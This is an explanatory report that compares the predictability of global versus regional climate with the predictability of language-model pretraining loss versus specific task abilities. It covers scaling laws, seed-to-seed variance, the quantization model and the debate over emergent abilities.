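# Global warming and regional climate as an analogy for AI training loss and task abilities

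## What the analogy compares

Climate scientists project global warming fairly well, but they project changes in a single region's rainfall much less well. Likewise, before AI developers train a large language model, they can forecast its average error at predicting text, but they often cannot tell which tasks it will master. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar comparison in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He called the average error "super predictable", sometimes to several significant figures, but said specific abilities such as arithmetic or programming are very hard to predict. He compared this to weather, where people can predict statistical averages but "the weather on one particular day is very hard to predict".

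The remark can be read as comparing climate with a single day's weather, where the average is taken over time, or the whole planet with one region, where the average is taken over places. These are different problems. Climate models can get a river basin's mean rainfall over thirty years wrong, even though averaging over that period cancels out most of the day-to-day weather.

An ability seems more like a region's climate than a day's weather. Skill at arithmetic, for example, is a lasting property of a trained model, and testers measure it by averaging over many questions. One answer to one question would be closer to a day's weather. Amodei spoke only of averages over time, so comparing the global mean with a region extends the remark, but this comparison is more useful than the original for forecasting abilities.

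### Loss and abilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the units of text the model handles, usually words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues counted about 1.4 tokens per word in their collection of web pages (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020). In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, an algorithm runs the model over billions or trillions of tokens and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

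Pretraining loss is a model's average error on held-out text, meaning text kept out of the training data. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. That error is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred, so a lower loss means better predictions. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a fair draw among seven or eight tokens.

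Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining. All later training is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted based on a grade for each attempt. Users care about downstream capability, which is what the model can do on a particular task. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, contains multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.

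A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss, or a score, from model size, data or computing power. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and described their final losses with one equation:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted pretraining loss.
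- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model, and no amount of training removes this part.
- A/N^a is the penalty for a model of limited size. It shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^b is the penalty for limited training. It shrinks as D grows.
- E, A, B, a and b are constants, which researchers estimate from smaller training runs.

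Some of the published constants were far off, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the original paper printed rounded values. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 data points off one of the original figures and refitted the equation, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The original B was 410.7 and b was about 0.285. The best use of a compute budget is about 70 training tokens per parameter with the original constants and about 20 with the new ones. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their recommendations, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the new constants give two penalties that total 0.157 and a predicted loss of 1.974. A model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data would need about a hundredth of the compute, since compute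 is roughly 6 × N × D, and its predicted loss is 2.173. The equation, which has no term for any task, therefore predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 9%.

### Global warming and regional climate

Global mean temperature is surface temperature averaged over the whole planet, usually expressed as a change from a reference period. Forcing is an externally caused change in the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases cause warming, and most aerosols, which are fine airborne particles, cause cooling. The climate also fluctuates without any forcing, which is called internal variability.

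Global climate models calculate how the atmosphere and ocean respond to forcing. They divide both into grid cells, typically around a hundred kilometres across, and apply the laws of physics from cell to cell. A thunderstorm is smaller than a cell, so modellers represent it by parameterization. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science* describes parameterization as the assumption that statistical averages, which depend on the large scales, determine the small-scale processes. The local quantities that farmers and city planners need, such as the heaviest downpour of a decade, often depend on these small-scale processes.

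Global mean temperature and training loss are both weighted averages, but their weights have different origins. A region's weight in the global mean depends on its area, while the weights in a loss depend on the mix of text that people assembled. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 45% of Chinchilla's training text from a web collection, 30% from books and 4% from computer code. On held-out text with the same mix, code would account for only about 4% of the tokens, however much a user may care about programming.

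### How good the aggregate forecasts are

Climate projections can be checked against a long record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, four ran too warm and three too cool. A projection can fail because the model has the physics wrong, or because its makers misjudged how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people would emit. To separate these causes, the study also compared the ratio of warming to change in forcing in the models with the same ratio in the observations. By that test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent.

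The climate scientist James Hansen's middle scenario of 1988 shows why the distinction matters. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing, and its ratio of warming to forcing agrees with observations. Correcting for forcing does not improve every projection. The projections' average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. The projections have a good record, but they are far less precise than what Amodei described for loss.

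Loss forecasts have a shorter history. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Their fits were smooth, but later work contradicted some of the advice they drew from them. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

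More recent forecasts can be very precise. The open research project Marin registered a prediction of the final loss for the largest model in its Delphi series before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the training run, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin Community's page for one of the smaller models in the series.

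One accurate forecast does not show that every fit is reliable. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted Hoffmann's equation to the runs in the original data that used less compute, then tested it on runs with up to 50 times more. Its predictions became less accurate as the gap in compute grew. Their own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes per update, was more accurate at up to 1,000 times the compute.

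Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training results from the literature and searched for alternative constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. A factor of 14 matters a great deal to a company paying for the compute, but it changes the loss little because the curve is so flat. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model trained with one-fourteenth of Chinchilla's compute would have a loss only about 5% higher.

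Climate models project warming for a given path of forcing, just as scaling laws project loss for a given model size and amount of data. But AI developers choose the model size and amount of data themselves, while climate modellers have to guess at the emissions of all humanity. This probably explains some of the extra precision in loss forecasts. Climate models also rest on physical laws that scientists knew long before anyone built a model, whereas Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their scaling laws. Three years later, Amodei told Patel that scaling was still almost entirely an empirical fact.

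### From the average to the parts

Kaplan and colleagues suspected that smooth loss might hide uneven change in what models can do. They compared this to an economy, whose steady growth doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues later argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models combine predictable loss on a broad range of text with unpredictable specific capabilities. Some task scores had jumped abruptly as models grew. They were worried because predictable loss makes it safer to invest in ever larger models, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to know what the finished product will do once people use it.

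Amodei co-wrote the paper, which already compares daily weather with seasonal averages. But the paper's explanation fits regions better than days. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that any specific task is a tiny slice of everything a model might output, so it can change quickly while the whole changes smoothly. A task is part of that whole, as a region is part of the globe.

They also pointed out that language models accept any input, so whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody happens to try the right prompt. This has no good counterpart in climate, because every region of the Earth is on the map, while nobody has a complete list of tasks.

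Chinchilla is a small example of how a model can do better than another on average but worse in some subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher, an older model with four times as many parameters and about the same training compute. Chinchilla predicted all 19 of the text collections in one test set better than Gopher did, and its average on MMLU was more than seven points higher. It scored higher in 51 of the 57 subjects and tied in two. It did worse in the other four, including college mathematics, where it got 32% against Gopher's 37% even though it predicted mathematical text better. Some of these subject tests have only about a hundred questions, so a gap of five points may well be chance, but the average alone still would not have shown which subjects to worry about.

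How closely the parts follow the overall trend depends on what counts as a part. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on text from other sources, including books and Wikipedia, the losses fell roughly in step with the loss on the kind of text used in training, with a nearly constant gap. In the analogy, these sources are regions that closely follow the global trend. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) reports more mixed results from 255 models. As compute grew, performance across academic subjects on MMLU converged, gaps between regional dialects of English shifted with the size of the population that speaks them, and some kinds of risky behaviour increased while others did not. Climate results are also mixed. Predictions of global warming have succeeded, but some regional changes, such as the cooling of the eastern tropical Pacific, have been surprising.

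The table below compares the two forecasting problems. The content of each column comes from its own field, but the pairing is this report's own.

| | Climate | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Global mean temperature | Pretraining loss |
| Local quantity | Temperature, rainfall or extremes in one region | Downstream capability on one task |
| Driver | Forcing | Model size, training data and compute |
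| Method for getting from aggregate to local | Pattern scaling; downscaling | Capability indexes; two-step prediction of task scores |

The analogy's practical interest lies in the last row. Pattern scaling estimates a local change as a fixed coefficient times the global mean warming. Downscaling derives local information from the coarse output of a global model, either statistically or with a finer model of one region. In AI, a capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, which researchers can use to try to estimate its other scores. To forecast benchmark results, Marin Community first predicts a smooth quantity, such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and then converts this into a score with a curve fitted to other models. The driver row omits post-training because the loss equation does, although post-training can greatly change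 what a model does on a task.

This similarity alone is weak evidence that methods from climate science will work for AI. Many averages are easier to predict than their parts, as the comparison with economic growth shows, but that doesn't justify using economic methods to forecast rainfall. The case for borrowing from climate science depends on whether the same mechanisms make the details harder to predict than the aggregate in both fields.

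## Why an average is steadier than its parts

Climate projections and loss forecasts share at least one mechanism, which is that random deviations partly cancel in an average because some parts come out above their expected values and others below. How much they cancel depends on the number of parts and on whether the parts tend to deviate together.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Imagine repeating the same century, or the same training run, many times. Each of n parts, such as regions or tasks, varies between repeats with standard deviation s, which is the typical size of its deviations. The correlation between any two parts is r. It is 1 if they always deviate together and 0 if their deviations are unrelated. The variance, or squared standard deviation, of the sum consists of n terms of size s², one for each part, and n(n−1) terms of size r·s², two for each pair. Dividing by n² gives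 the variance of the average:

variance = s²/n + r·s²·(n−1)/n

With 100 parts and s = 1, if r = 0, the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the average is ten times steadier than a single part. If r = 0.1, the variance is 0.109 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the average of 100 weakly correlated parts is only about as steady as the average of nine unrelated ones. Adding more parts hardly helps, because the first term shrinks towards zero while the second approaches r·s². Even with a million parts, the standard deviation would be about 0.32. Slightly negative correlations make the average steadier than it would be with unrelated parts. With r = −0.005, the standard deviation for 100 parts falls to 0.07.

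The formula covers only random deviations. Greenhouse gases push nearly every region towards warming in every repeat, and extra compute lowers the loss on most kinds of text. Averaging doesn't cancel these shared changes, so a trend can be obvious in the average and hard to see in one part.

Neighbouring regions of a planet share weather systems, so averaging over them removes less noise than averaging over distant places. A model's loss averages over far more parts than a global temperature does. If the errors on ten million test tokens were unrelated, their average would be about 3,000 times steadier than the error on one token. This is a good guide to how little the loss depends on the choice of test text, but not to how much it varies between training runs, because a model that fails to learn a skill does worse on every token that needs it, and those errors rise together. Similarly, a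 thousand benchmark questions that all require the same skill may behave more like a single part than a thousand separate ones.

### Rerunning the climate

Climate modellers can simulate the same period many times, which is impossible with the real climate. Deser, Phillips and colleagues (2010), in *Uncertainty in climate change projections*, ran one global climate model 40 times for the years 2000 to 2060. All runs had the same forcing, with carbon dioxide rising from about 380 to 570 parts per million, and started with the same ocean, land and sea ice conditions. They differed only in their initial atmospheric conditions, which came from different days in December 1999 and January 2000 of an earlier simulation.

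Modellers call this an initial-condition ensemble. *Strength in Numbers*, by Deser, Lehner and colleagues, reports that modellers made even smaller changes in some later ensembles, altering initial atmospheric temperatures by as little as 10^-14 degrees. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, such differences grow until the runs have unrelated weather.

The table shows how much winters warmed between 2005 and 2060 in the 40 runs, in degrees Celsius.

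| Area | Run with least warming | Run with most warming |
|---|---|---|
| All land | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Contiguous United States | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Seattle | −0.1 | 4.1 |
| Mazatlán, Mexico | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Seattle's winters cooled slightly in one run and warmed by about four degrees in another, with the same model and the same emissions. The range for all land was about a tenth as wide. Part of this steadiness comes from negative correlation, since runs with more warming in the United States tended to have less in Canada, China and parts of the tropical eastern Pacific. But a bigger area is not always steadier. The United States as a whole varied more than Mazatlán because subtropical winters vary less. The formula does not account for this difference, since it assumes that all parts vary equally.

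Precipitation was even less certain. In the 40 runs, winter precipitation rose by 6 to 8% over all land and by 9 to 18% over northern North America. For Seattle, and even for areas as large as the southern half of North America, it rose in some runs and fell in others, with results from roughly 23% less to 17% more.

Random weather can alter a trend over half a century. To test this, Deser and colleagues ran the atmospheric part of the model alone for 10,000 years, with an ocean surface that repeated the same seasonal cycle every year, and cut the result into 178 segments of 56 years. Outside the tropics, air pressure trends varied about as much between these segments as between the 40 full runs, so random weather was enough to produce most of that spread. In the tropics, the ocean mattered more, and rainfall trends varied two to three times as much when it could interact with the atmosphere.

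Averaging over runs can also help with a single region. The weather in different runs is unrelated, so r = 0 and the noise keeps shrinking as runs are added, leaving the forced response, the change due to forcing alone. Deser and colleagues estimated that detecting it takes about 8/(X/σ)² runs, where X is the forced change and σ is the standard deviation between runs. A change as large as σ takes eight runs, and a change half as large takes 32. For temperature, where the direction of change is known in advance, the 8 becomes a 4. Fewer than three runs were enough to detect warming by the 2050s in most places, but rainfall changes in the northern middle latitudes took more than 15.

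The forced response does not predict what Seattle will experience, since the real climate has only one run. In the later study, Deser and colleagues compared ensembles from seven models to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Differences between the forced responses come from the models themselves, so better models could reduce them. The spread within each ensemble is largely irreducible once the starting state loses its influence, typically within a few years over land. The 2010 study estimated that internal variability accounts for at least half of the spread between different models' projected trends for 2005 to 2060.

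Models can also get this variability wrong. One of the seven overestimated the variability of 50-year temperature trends by up to 50% in parts of western North America and northern Eurasia. A better model would narrow the stated range there, but only to the range produced by the real climate's variability.

### Rerunning the training

A language model starts training with random parameters and reads its data in random order. Both depend on a random seed, a number that sets the computer's random number generator. Retraining with only the seed changed is much like rerunning a climate model from a slightly different atmosphere, though this comparison is the report's own.

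The loss hardly changes between seeds. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of five training runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008, or about 0.8% in perplexity.

Benchmark averages can be fairly steady too. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, an existing family of open models, making ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. On the four benchmarks where all the models beat guessing, only two of the 50 runs were more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both were at the largest size, and their losses had spiked during training. On some harder benchmarks every model was guessing, so the steady scores there are little evidence about ability.

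Runs with similar scores still gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found it was about 0.5 by the end of training. On questions with four equally popular options, two runs would then pick the same option only about five times in eight. Much of this disagreement cancels out in the total score.

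Somewhat larger models show the same pattern. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that across three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters, the average over many tasks varied by 0.5 points, while the score on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, varied by 1.6 points. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters differed greatly on several benchmarks, even when the data order was fixed. Perplexity on Wikipedia text and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, were relatively stable.

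Most results depend little on the seed, but some depend on it a lot. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the cases it was 0.16 or more. The phenomena with large gaps tended to be those the models had only partly learned.

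*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning, a form of post-training, with a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The choice of questions alone gave an uncertainty of plus or minus 3.4 points, and the variation between seeds was about twice as large. If two training methods are compared using a single run of each, a gap of a few points could easily be luck.

### When scores split into two clusters

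A standard deviation can hide the fact that scores fall into two separate clusters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster, with few runs in between. The share of runs in the high cluster grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model per size, as is usual, could see a sudden jump if the run at one size landed in the low cluster and the run at the next size landed in the high one.

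When the scores of training runs fall into two clusters, the average may not be close to any run's score. If nine runs in ten score 100% and the tenth scores zero, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is 30 points, but no run scores 90%. A useful forecast would give the probability of success and the score of a successful run separately.

In the same study, Zhao and colleagues also tested real language models. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the scores of the models with half a billion parameters formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When more than 20% was MMLU, all 80 models scored around or above the guessing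 level. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters did so with only 10% MMLU.

The models in the low cluster had not learned to answer in the required format, so the experiment is better evidence of luck in learning a format than of luck in learning law or chemistry. The models' loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters, so the scoring rule alone does not explain the clustering. But the distribution of their training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak.

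Larger models can differ more from one another than smaller ones do. In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained models on sentences that fit two rules for forming English questions, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

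For a fixed task, though, larger models usually seem to succeed more reliably. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each model in the Pythia reruns could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned to, but all ten seeds at 160 million parameters did, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing still varied from seed to seed.

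Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely cause. A model's attention heads determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. The ability appeared abruptly when several heads learned to attend to the right tokens, such as the previous token and those in the earlier copy of the sequence. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into a version of the model from just before the jump, that version immediately gained most of the missing performance. The random timing seems to come from when the heads learn where to attend.

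### How sudden skills could give a smooth loss

If skills appear suddenly, the loss needs an explanation for its smoothness. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed one that rests on three assumptions:

- Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first.
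- The quanta's frequencies of use follow a power law. The k-th quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^-(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum. The token's loss is u if the model has not learned that quantum and a lower value, v, if it has. After the model has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is v plus (u − v) times the share of tokens that need a quantum it lacks. That share, summed over all the quanta beyond n, is roughly proportional to n^-α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the loss above v falls as a power law in model size with exponent α.

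The effect of data can be derived similarly. If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, rarer quanta require more data. The number of quanta learned, n, then grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), so the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is smaller than α.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data built to satisfy the assumptions. The data contained 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. Some subtasks were much more common than others. The networks learned each one abruptly, roughly from most to least common, and the total loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the required structure.

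They measured the loss of Pythia models on about ten million tokens of real text. The loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.083, although the largest model didn't fit the curve. With that exponent as α, the formula implies that about one token in 22,000 uses the 1,000th quantum. If learning it lowered the loss on those tokens by 5, a very large improvement, the average would fall by about 0.0002. That is less than a thirtieth of the standard deviation between seeds in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, so a model could gain or lose such a skill without visibly changing its loss.

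The direct evidence for quanta in language is weaker. Loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggested that most tokens depend on several quanta. They also admitted that learning might be gradual, and said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. With only one run per size, some of the sharp drops could have been noise.

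They then grouped 10,000 tokens by how the model's parameters would have to change to predict each one better. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with quite different values.

A clearer problem, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), is that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, though it predicts the one for parameters well. The model also underestimates the exponent for data in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit of Hoffmann's equation. From their parameter exponent of 0.348, it would predict about 0.258 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative in which models learn skills one after another,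 like falling dominoes, and the two exponents are equal. This fits published scaling laws better, though the paper does not present it as a full account.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that the results are often hard to interpret, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent. If one missing skill prevents a model from learning ten others, their failures are correlated and cancel less in the average.

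Researchers still use the idea despite these problems. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law from it in which model size and data jointly limit the number of skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more flexible network design should improve faster with scale. Neither use directly tests whether skills are discrete. Kangaslahti and colleagues reported a more relevant result in 2026, cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026). When they split a language model's loss by groups of examples, they found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

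### Chance or ignorance

Abilities could still be predictable under the quantization model. If models always learned skills in order of usefulness, a developer who knew how often each skill helps in the training text could forecast when it would appear, as Michaud and colleagues noted. A failure to forecast it would then come from missing information. The seed experiments show that chance also matters, because runs with the same data and model size can learn different things.

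For broad benchmarks, much of the forecasting error seems to come from missing information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how scores on 66 tasks would develop during training. Its inputs were the scores from the first 20% of a run and the probabilities that the model being trained gave to individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method, which converts average loss into a score with a fitted curve. The usual method had this larger error even though it used the true future loss.

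Hu and colleagues also tested a version that used only the early scores, with no information about loss. On nine of the ten main benchmarks they listed, this version achieved most of the improvement over the usual method. Early scores already reflect some of the run's luck, which nobody could have known before training began. So the 44% gain shows that average loss leaves out a lot of useful information, but it does not show that 44% of the error in a forecast made before training is avoidable.

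Chance can matter far more for a narrow skill that models of a given size only sometimes learn. In Zhao's grammar test, chance made the difference between 0% and 100%. Larger models may learn that skill every time, but they will probably learn some harder skills only sometimes, so their performance on those harder tasks would still be uncertain.

Even this chance differs from chaos in the climate. Forecasters cannot measure the atmosphere to within 10^-14 degrees, whereas developers know the seed exactly but have no known way to work out its effects without doing the training. Developers can also test a model during training, and Baherwani and colleagues found that the abilities they studied did not disappear once learned. In contrast, knowledge of the climate's starting state stops being useful for forecasts over land within a few years. Developers can also change the odds, as Zhao and colleagues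 did by adding more MMLU questions, or train again if a run turns out badly.

Before training, however, a developer has much the same problem as a planner in Seattle, because even a perfect scaling law might give only the odds that a model will gain an ability. No one knows how large this irreducible uncertainty is for the biggest models. Measuring it would take several seeds for each of several training methods, like the ensembles from seven climate models, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes repeated training with new seeds as too expensive at large scale. It instead uses the variation between the last saved versions of a single run, which cannot reveal a skill that this run never learned but a run with another seed would have.

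## How smooth change becomes sudden change in scores and impacts

A model's score can rise suddenly even though the skill behind it improves steadily. This can happen when the score depends on many small successes at once or changes only when some quantity passes a threshold. Some of the damage from global warming also depends on thresholds, so a steady rise in temperature can have abrupt effects.

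### An answer of twenty tokens

Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the grader accepts it only if all of them are correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and an error on one token does not affect the others, the chance of a correct answer is p^20.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
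| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom, the accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, but the score rises about seventyfold. Small errors in forecasting the accuracy per token likewise become larger errors in the score. If a developer predicts an accuracy of 0.95 per token and the actual accuracy is 0.94 or 0.96, the score will be 29% or 44% instead of 36%.

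A short test can also hide early progress. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 per token gets 14 of the 20 tokens right on average, but only about one whole answer in 1,250. On a test with 100 questions, it would probably score zero, the same as a model with no ability at the task. Sampling a great many answers to each question and recording how often one passes can reveal the difference. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, which makes the chance of solving a task predictable from small models.

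Longer answers need more scale, such as model size or compute, before improvement shows in the scores. According to *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), if the error rate on each part of an answer falls in proportion to scale^-α, improvement on a k-part answer shows at roughly k^(1/α) times the scale needed for a one-part answer. With α = 0.5, a 20-part answer needs about 400 times the scale.

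Real errors are not independent, and this can change the score a lot. If a model got every token right on half the questions and 60% of the tokens right on the rest, its average accuracy per token would still be 0.80, but it would answer about half the questions correctly instead of 1%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples and compared the models by training compute, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication).

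On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, in the model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOPs to rise above that level. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while the largest ones, trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23, did much better.

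Results on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, show how such a pattern can mislead developers. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, later beat guessing without the major design change they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring rules explained part of the pattern. On six tasks with sudden jumps, loss on the correct answers began to improve at model sizes where scores were still near chance. But they could not predict from the loss when the scores would rise. They also pointed out that jumps occurred on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to produce a long answer without a mistake.

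In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps were explained by scoring rules and tests that were too small. They had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers as correct, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest model sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact answers.

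Schaeffer and his colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. More than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. This percentage is informative because BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image models by choosing a suitable rule. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

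That conclusion was too broad. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks at many points during training. Models of different sizes had about the same scores when they had the same loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores were no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar collection of Chinese exams, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

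Du and colleagues repeated the test on the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures, including the average probability of the correct option, and still found the threshold. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but that didn't show the models were learning answers, because a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random one averages 1.5, while one that gives each a probability of 25% scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

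Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the Brier score as evidence that LaMDA's abilities grew smoothly. A smooth Brier curve is weak evidence of this unless the score is also better than uniform guessing would give.

Du and colleagues proposed this formula:

score above guessing = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

- L is the pretraining loss.
- η is the threshold for the task.
- f is a function that rises as L falls.

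Assume that the amount of data is fixed and that the loss follows L = L∞ + (N0/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss of an infinitely large model and N0 is a constant. The loss then falls smoothly as N grows, but the score starts to rise only when the loss reaches η, which happens at a threshold model size of N = N0 · (η − L∞)^(-1/α). With α = 0.35, a task whose gap between η and L∞ is 10% smaller needs a model about 35% larger before its score starts to rise.

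The formula is hard to use for forecasting because the score is flat above η, so a developer whose models have not yet reached the threshold cannot tell from their scores where it is. The value of 2.2 is also not universal, since loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens. Once the loss falls below the threshold, scores climb gradually rather than jump.

### Jumps in the ability itself

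In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The evidence now supports both positions, in different cases. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

Some of the clearest evidence for real jumps comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who analysed the existing Pythia reruns. They tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next token. It stayed very small for much of training, then rose abruptly between two saved versions of the model. A scoring rule that requires exact answers could not have produced this jump, because the probability is a continuous measure and involves only one token.

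In a simpler experiment, they trained a small network to calculate each bit of a 16-bit string from three bits of another string. The total loss stayed flat for long periods and fell sharply each time the network learned which bits determined one of the outputs. When they biased the network's attention towards the right bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost instantly. So the drops were sudden because the relevant bits were hard to find.

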